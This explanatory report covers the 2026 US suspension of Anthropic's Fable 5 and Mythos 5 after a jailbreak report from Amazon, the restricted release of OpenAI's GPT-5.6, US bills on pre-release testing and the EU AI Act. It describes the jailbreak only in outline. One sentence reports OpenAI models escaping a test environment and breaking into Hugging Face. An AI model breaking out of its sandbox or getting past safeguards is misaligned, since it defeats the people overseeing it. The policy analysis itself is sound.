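Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed most cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

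Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped its staff attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Another, quoted by Freifeld for Reuters, said the government had approved the release. These accounts all come from Anthropic's side. If they are right, the government took part in a review before release, let the launch go ahead, and acted against the model three days later.

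Relations were already poor, and not only because of the Pentagon dispute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the controls without being the only reason for them.

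### From a phone call to a licence requirement

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reports.

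Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. The two sides may be describing the same conversations, since a company that disputes how serious a fault is and asks for details can easily sound as if it is refusing.

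Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Quartz describes the 90 minutes as the order's notice period, but Anthropic says that deadline was given in the earlier phone call and had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. Users had lost both models by about 10 p.m.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. Even the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos model,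 was affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration, so an attacker would have gained very little from using Fable 5.

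Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had every reason to want this result, but it did get some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed a letter against the restrictions by 14 June, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 100 two days later. Most of them probably had not seen the report, so the letter is better evidence about how much they valued the models than about the jailbreak.

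Administration officials described a much more serious problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. That would amount to something close to a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It had also said on 12 June that the government's only evidence to it was verbal and concerned one narrow technique.

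Part of the disagreement comes from how the filters work. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past a filter still gets nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made Fable 5's much larger than any earlier model's. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had only obtained answers that fell within this margin. If so, a government that treats every bypass as dangerous will be hardest on the most cautious developers. A model with a narrower margin would have answered the same request without a jailbreak, and nobody would have reported it.

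Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the launch and repaired versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that opinion only after 12 June. Still, the letter went out a day after Jassy's call, so any evaluation of the jailbreak before then must have been brief.

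Officials had grounds for a short pause. The warning came from a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic had called the underlying model too dangerous for the public. If the report had been as bad as it first sounded, even a day's delay in acting would have mattered. That reasoning does not justify keeping Fable 5 offline for weeks, after testers had had time to compare it with models already on sale.

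### Export controls on a hosted model

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. It usually does this by publishing rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect without public comment. Kessler said such letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

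The department also treats some transfers inside the country as "deemed exports". If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in California, that may legally count as an export to the person's home country. The letter could therefore apply to Anthropic's own engineers who are foreign nationals.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One, a section of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a section of the export regulations, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Freifeld reports that the letter mentioned this risk. But Lutnick did not explain how Fable 5 would help such users.

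The hardest legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Users of Fable 5 never receive its weights. The law firm Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access and would be less necessary if the bureau already had that power.

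Commerce could answer that access to a model can give away the technology behind it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a release of technology.

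The letter's scope is a second difficulty. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied his requirement to foreigners of every nationality, including citizens of allied states. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

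Lawyers disagreed about how weak the case was. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare, written before the letter became public, found "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. A week later the department withdrew the controls, which were most of what Legion was asking the court to undo.

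Apart from the wording of the provisions, there was a mismatch of purpose: export controls keep a technology from certain people, but Commerce was using them to get a developer to repair a product. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls do not fit a cloud service. Companies do not ask for users' nationality at sign-up, users can disguise their location, and nothing in the directive stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the controls would have left the jailbreak available to Americans, including criminals.

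### The partial clearance and the lifting of the controls

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first talks ended that Tuesday without agreement, but on 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if officials were concerned about who might use the model, because they could vet Mythos 5's customers but not the general public.

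On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic restored access the next day.

The government attached conditions to the withdrawal, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The terms therefore covered models that Anthropic had not yet released, although the dispute had been about one jailbreak. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions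 if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic's account of its commitments is more detailed. It says it will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and its staff will work alongside the testers. It will also tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Much of this continued what Anthropic had been doing with CAISI since 2024.

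The technical fix was a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the filter made the product less useful to ordinary programmers and added little safety.

A more useful result may be the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic began to draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given officials and the company a specific question to test, though it would not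 have settled who was right on 12 June.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its release. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and Sol is the most capable. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick warned Altman against a public release without that approval.

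On 25 June it emerged that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to release its model first to a small group of approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

The preview began the next day with around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In a memo to staff reported by Quartz, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

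OpenAI did not think the model's abilities called for this. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "critical" level in its safety policy. It complied with the request as a short-term step towards a wider release, but argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and others.

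CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI announced the public launch that night and released the models on Thursday 9 July.

Altman said on the day that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent. He called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His account is some of the clearest public evidence that an American review changed a model or its safeguards before general release, but it is not strong evidence. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) notes that he gave no details, and he had good reason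 to be polite about officials whose goodwill he would need again.

### How long the government held up each model

| Model | Availability before the restriction | Start of the restriction | Return or general launch | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Public from 9 June | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| Claude Mythos 5, approved organisations | Selected partners from 9 June | 12 June | Clearance on 26 June | 14 |
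| Claude Mythos 5, other partners | Selected partners from 9 June | 12 June | 1 July at the earliest | 19 or more |
| GPT-5.6 | None | 26 June, with a preview for about 20 companies | 9 July | 13 |

The figures for Anthropic measure an interruption, since people lost tools they were already using. The legal controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 a day later. Some Glasswing partners may have waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its wider group of American and foreign partners.

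The 13-day figure for GPT-5.6 is a less certain measure of the delay the government caused, because it is based on the assumption that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 26 June. The government's delay was shorter if OpenAI would have staggered the launch anyway, and longer if the talks had already pushed back the preview. Altman's memo is consistent with a delay of about 13 days, since he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later".

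OpenAI showed the model to officials for about a month before the first partners got access. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 also ends at that point. The 13 days came afterwards, and the order sets no limit for that stage.

### A binding order and a request

Anthropic had to obey or risk prosecution. OpenAI could have legally launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but Fable 5 was still offline when it made its decision. Altman knew what the government could do to a company whose model he believed was comparable. Two weeks earlier, a person familiar with the Anthropic case had predicted this effect, telling Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

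Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later openly connected those controls to the voluntary review. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

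The request to OpenAI was much less disruptive than the export controls on Anthropic. Nobody lost a service they relied on, and OpenAI could prepare for the launch in the meantime. But a request gives outsiders less protection. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited specific laws, so lawyers could scrutinize its legal basis and a customer could challenge it in court. The White House did not publish the text of its request to OpenAI, and a customer left out of the preview had no order to challenge. The request also reached further in one respect, because the limit on GPT-5.6 determined which American companies could use the model, while the export controls restricted only foreign nationals.

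### Whether this was licensing

Critics from different political camps concluded that the government had created a licensing system without a law. The left-leaning Center for American Progress drew this conclusion from the two cases together, and Fortune (2026) called the arrangement ad hoc and opaque licensing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The free-market R Street Institute attacked the Fable order, and security executives warned that government licensing would weaken American laboratories.

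After reports that the White House had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order's clause against mandatory licensing.

That reply does not apply to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick explicitly imposed a licence requirement, and when he lifted it he wrote that his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5. The requirement covered only foreign nationals and came after the launch, so strictly speaking it was not a licence to release the model. In practice, though, the company could not offer the model to anyone until Lutnick withdrew the requirement.

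The reply is stronger for GPT-5.6, because no law required OpenAI to wait, but it is hard to accept as a description of what happened. Altman told his staff that the government was approving customers one by one. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted all the relevant agencies to test and approve the model first. In mid-June, an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

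Other facts count against calling it a general licensing system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although Anthropic said it could do everything described in the Amazon report. Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, and Axios mentions no government request to either company. Unlike a drug company, an AI developer in June 2026 could not look up what it had to submit or what standard it had to meet, and it could not be sure whether officials would take an interest in its model.

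"De facto licensing" is a fair name for how officials treated the most capable models between 12 June and 9 July. They decided who could have these models and when, which is the main power of a licensing authority, but had no application process or published criteria. It remains unknown what would have happened to a developer that refused. OpenAI cooperated, and officials and Anthropic still dispute whether Anthropic refused.

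The companies did not object to government power over releases as such. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A formal licensing law could have kept Fable 5 offline longer than 19 days, but Anthropic would have known the standard beforehand and could have appealed.

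### Launches from July to December

The companies kept giving the US government early access after July, as Anthropic had promised. American organisations reportedly tested Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September, the same month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The White House reportedly asked both companies to let US authorities test new models before UK AISI did, which makes sense only if officials expected to see the models before launch. By then, early access for the government had probably become routine for these two developers.

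It is harder to establish whether officials delayed any of these launches than it was in June. The public learned about the limits on GPT-5.6 because Altman's memo leaked and OpenAI then criticised the process in its announcement. A company that gets its model back after 30 days and launches on schedule has no reason to mention the review, and if a company postpones a launch date it never published, outsiders have no planned date to compare with the actual one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as a public and a restricted version of the same model. The release date alone does not rule out a delay for these models or for Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber.

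## Bills in Congress to make testing mandatory

No federal law requires AI developers to submit their models for testing before release, though members of both parties in Congress have proposed one. Most of their early bills would have let developers release a model without anyone's approval, but some of the bills under consideration in December would require approval first.

### Why a president needs Congress

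A president can tell agencies to test AI models, but needs a statute to make a company submit one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that an approval system created without new legislation would fail under the major questions doctrine, by which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over something of great economic or political importance. Presidents have so far used laws on defence supply and exports, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

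A statute could specify what triggers a review, how long officials have, where a developer can appeal and what the public is told. It could also fund the work. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for its clearinghouse.

The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. It argues that the unpublished framework could let officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical and comes from an opponent of the administration, but nothing in the order would prevent it. The centre accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to subject that power to mandatory disclosure, court review and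 possibly a congressional override.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, about six months before Mythos Preview. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and give the department the information it asked for. Anyone who released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

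A developer would therefore have to cooperate before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass a test. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, which could be stricter.

In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The Risk Evaluation Act had not become law by early December.

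### From the Great American draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in early June 2026. The draft would establish CAISI in law and require developers to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and to report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Private "independent verification organisations" licensed by CAISI would audit the developers. A violation would cost $1 million.

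DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the audits would take place twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked for one. The verifiers would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. These provisions would expire after three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, while industry critics called the audits aggressive.

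On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and adds duties as developers get bigger:

- Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report on its abilities, restrictions and risk assessments, before or at the same time as deploying it.
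- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish a risk-management plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, must in addition hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are good enough.

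The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder than the annual auditor's job, which is only to check whether the company followed its own plan. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons, cyberattacks, crimes committed without human oversight, or loss of control.

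None of this requires a developer to delay a launch, since it can publish the report on launch day. A large developer must register with the Commerce Department before operating a frontier model, but the registration form covers ownership and contacts, not the model. The bill addresses the stages before release better than most American schemes do. Large developers must send the department a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. A developer that gives a model to partners in confidence, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, can postpone the public report only if it sends the report to the department by the time the partners get the model.

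The requirement to hire a verifier would take effect slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If it then licensed the first verifier at the end of 2027, the largest companies would have until the end of 2028 to hire one. Another weakness is that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

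### Emergency orders

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is separate from the Act's audits. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

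Under these rules, the Secretary could still have shut down Fable 5 for 19 days in June, because a provisional order lasts longer than 19 days. But he would first have had to make a preliminary determination of a present or impending risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and normally to give Anthropic a chance to fix the fault. That determination would have been very hard to defend on the public evidence about the Amazon jailbreak.

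The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", but that wording doesn't cover restrictions on other grounds. Commerce justified its June letter partly by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future Secretary could cite the same risk to avoid the hearing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

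Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to cut off users, disable a system or shut it down completely, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It would not require testing before release.

The bill covers a system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and if the company offers it as a service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill therefore doesn't cover developers that only publish weights, which makes some sense, since they can't shut off a model that other people are running.

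The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident: unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, or loss of control. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the provisions on emergency orders.

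Congressman Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He introduced it after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. But the bill may not cover that case, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and a company could argue that an escape from a test is still part of the test.

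| Proposal | Covers | Who examines the model | Must release wait? | Penalties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Until the developer has complied | At least $1 million a day | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Only for a safety report | $1 million per violation | Discussion draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
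| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | No, but a report is due by launch | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Not passed; since revised |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Hosted systems above $100 million in computing cost, from companies earning $500 million from them | Nobody before release | No | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million under an emergency order | Not passed |

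### After the midterm elections

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. In mid-September they were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups objected to trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In a letter, they asked for mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and public deployment (ARI, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*,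 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) puts their majorities at 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate. The law firm expects the new Congress to question companies about how they test models before release. It also expects questions about CAISI, which the administration has renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Democrats may not be able to pass a law alone. With 55 seats, they need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto the result.

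The proposals became stricter after the election. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it is a true licensing law. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have displaced parts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

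These bills have little time left to pass in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### What the developers asked for

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law in early June 2026. The plan would set a waiting period and make a CAISI evaluation mandatory during it, but the evaluation could not block a release. It would also write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override the states, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

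Khan's main objection in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is that the plan might leave neither working state laws nor a working federal system for some years. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or the speed at which AI improves itself, two of the risks CAISI would have to evaluate. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests were ready. Khan also questions the plan's reliance on private assessors. With only about five frontier laboratories, she suggests, a government team might be quicker and more independent. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, whom developers would choose and pay.

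Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic went further by proposing tests modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, which would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Anthropic kept that position when export controls took its best models offline two days later.

Both companies would gain from the laws they proposed. A single federal law is cheaper to follow than several state ones, and a large laboratory can absorb testing costs that would hurt a new competitor. But Anthropic's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own products, which commercial advantage alone does not easily explain.

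### Whether blocking a model restrains speech

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Opponents of licensing can argue that a model is software, that people communicate through software, and that a language model's whole function is to produce expression. They can add that users have a right to speak with its help and that readers have a right to receive what it writes.

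Mark and Scher reply that a model's weights are closer to machinery. Engineers discuss training algorithms and publish papers about them, so the law probably protects those algorithms. Nobody reads or debates a model's billions of parameters, which serve as instructions to a computer. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design may be expressive but whose fire exits the city can still regulate. The comparison is imperfect because a model produces text and a building does not. Their reply is still persuasive when officials block a model because it can break into computers, but it would be much weaker if officials made approval depend on the model's political answers.

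The closest court cases concern ordinary software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. An appeal panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend the protection to object code, and its decision is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court protected source code but held that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeal court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

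These rulings favour the government on weights, but none involved an AI model. Mark and Scher still described the question as unsettled in September 2025. The Fable dispute might have led to a ruling, but Commerce withdrew its controls a week after an Anthropic customer sued.

Even if weights are speech, a licensing law could survive a First Amendment challenge with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to meeting these requirements. They have fixed time limits and put the burden on the Secretary, although the developer has to start the challenge. The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable because a company's request for reconsideration fails if the Secretary does not answer.

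## The European Union's duty to document risks before launch

The European Union already has a binding law on frontier models, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the models' dangers, reduce them and report on both. Developers don't need anyone's approval under the act before a launch. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office, which has sole authority over general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

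### Which models carry "systemic risk"

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model will do large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its impact is equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2023. The Commission can amend this threshold, whereas officials under the FRONTIER Act could only raise theirs.

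Under Article 52, as reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's site, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company that plans a very large training run may therefore have to report the model before training ends. The company can contest the presumption, but it must base its argument on what the model can do, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that a company failed to report.

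Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the machines it runs on. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's general paperwork unless they carry systemic risk. On paper, the Act therefore covers a Chinese open-weight model offered in Europe as well as a closed American one.

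### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act states these duties in a few lines. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and which companies may choose to sign. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers systemic-risk models.

A developer that signs the chapter first writes a framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. The framework covers when the company will test a model during development, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it expects to need as models become more capable, and who inside the company is responsible. The developer must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch, then give the AI Office a copy within five business days.

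The developer must then assess the particular model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control. It must also look for others. For each danger, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

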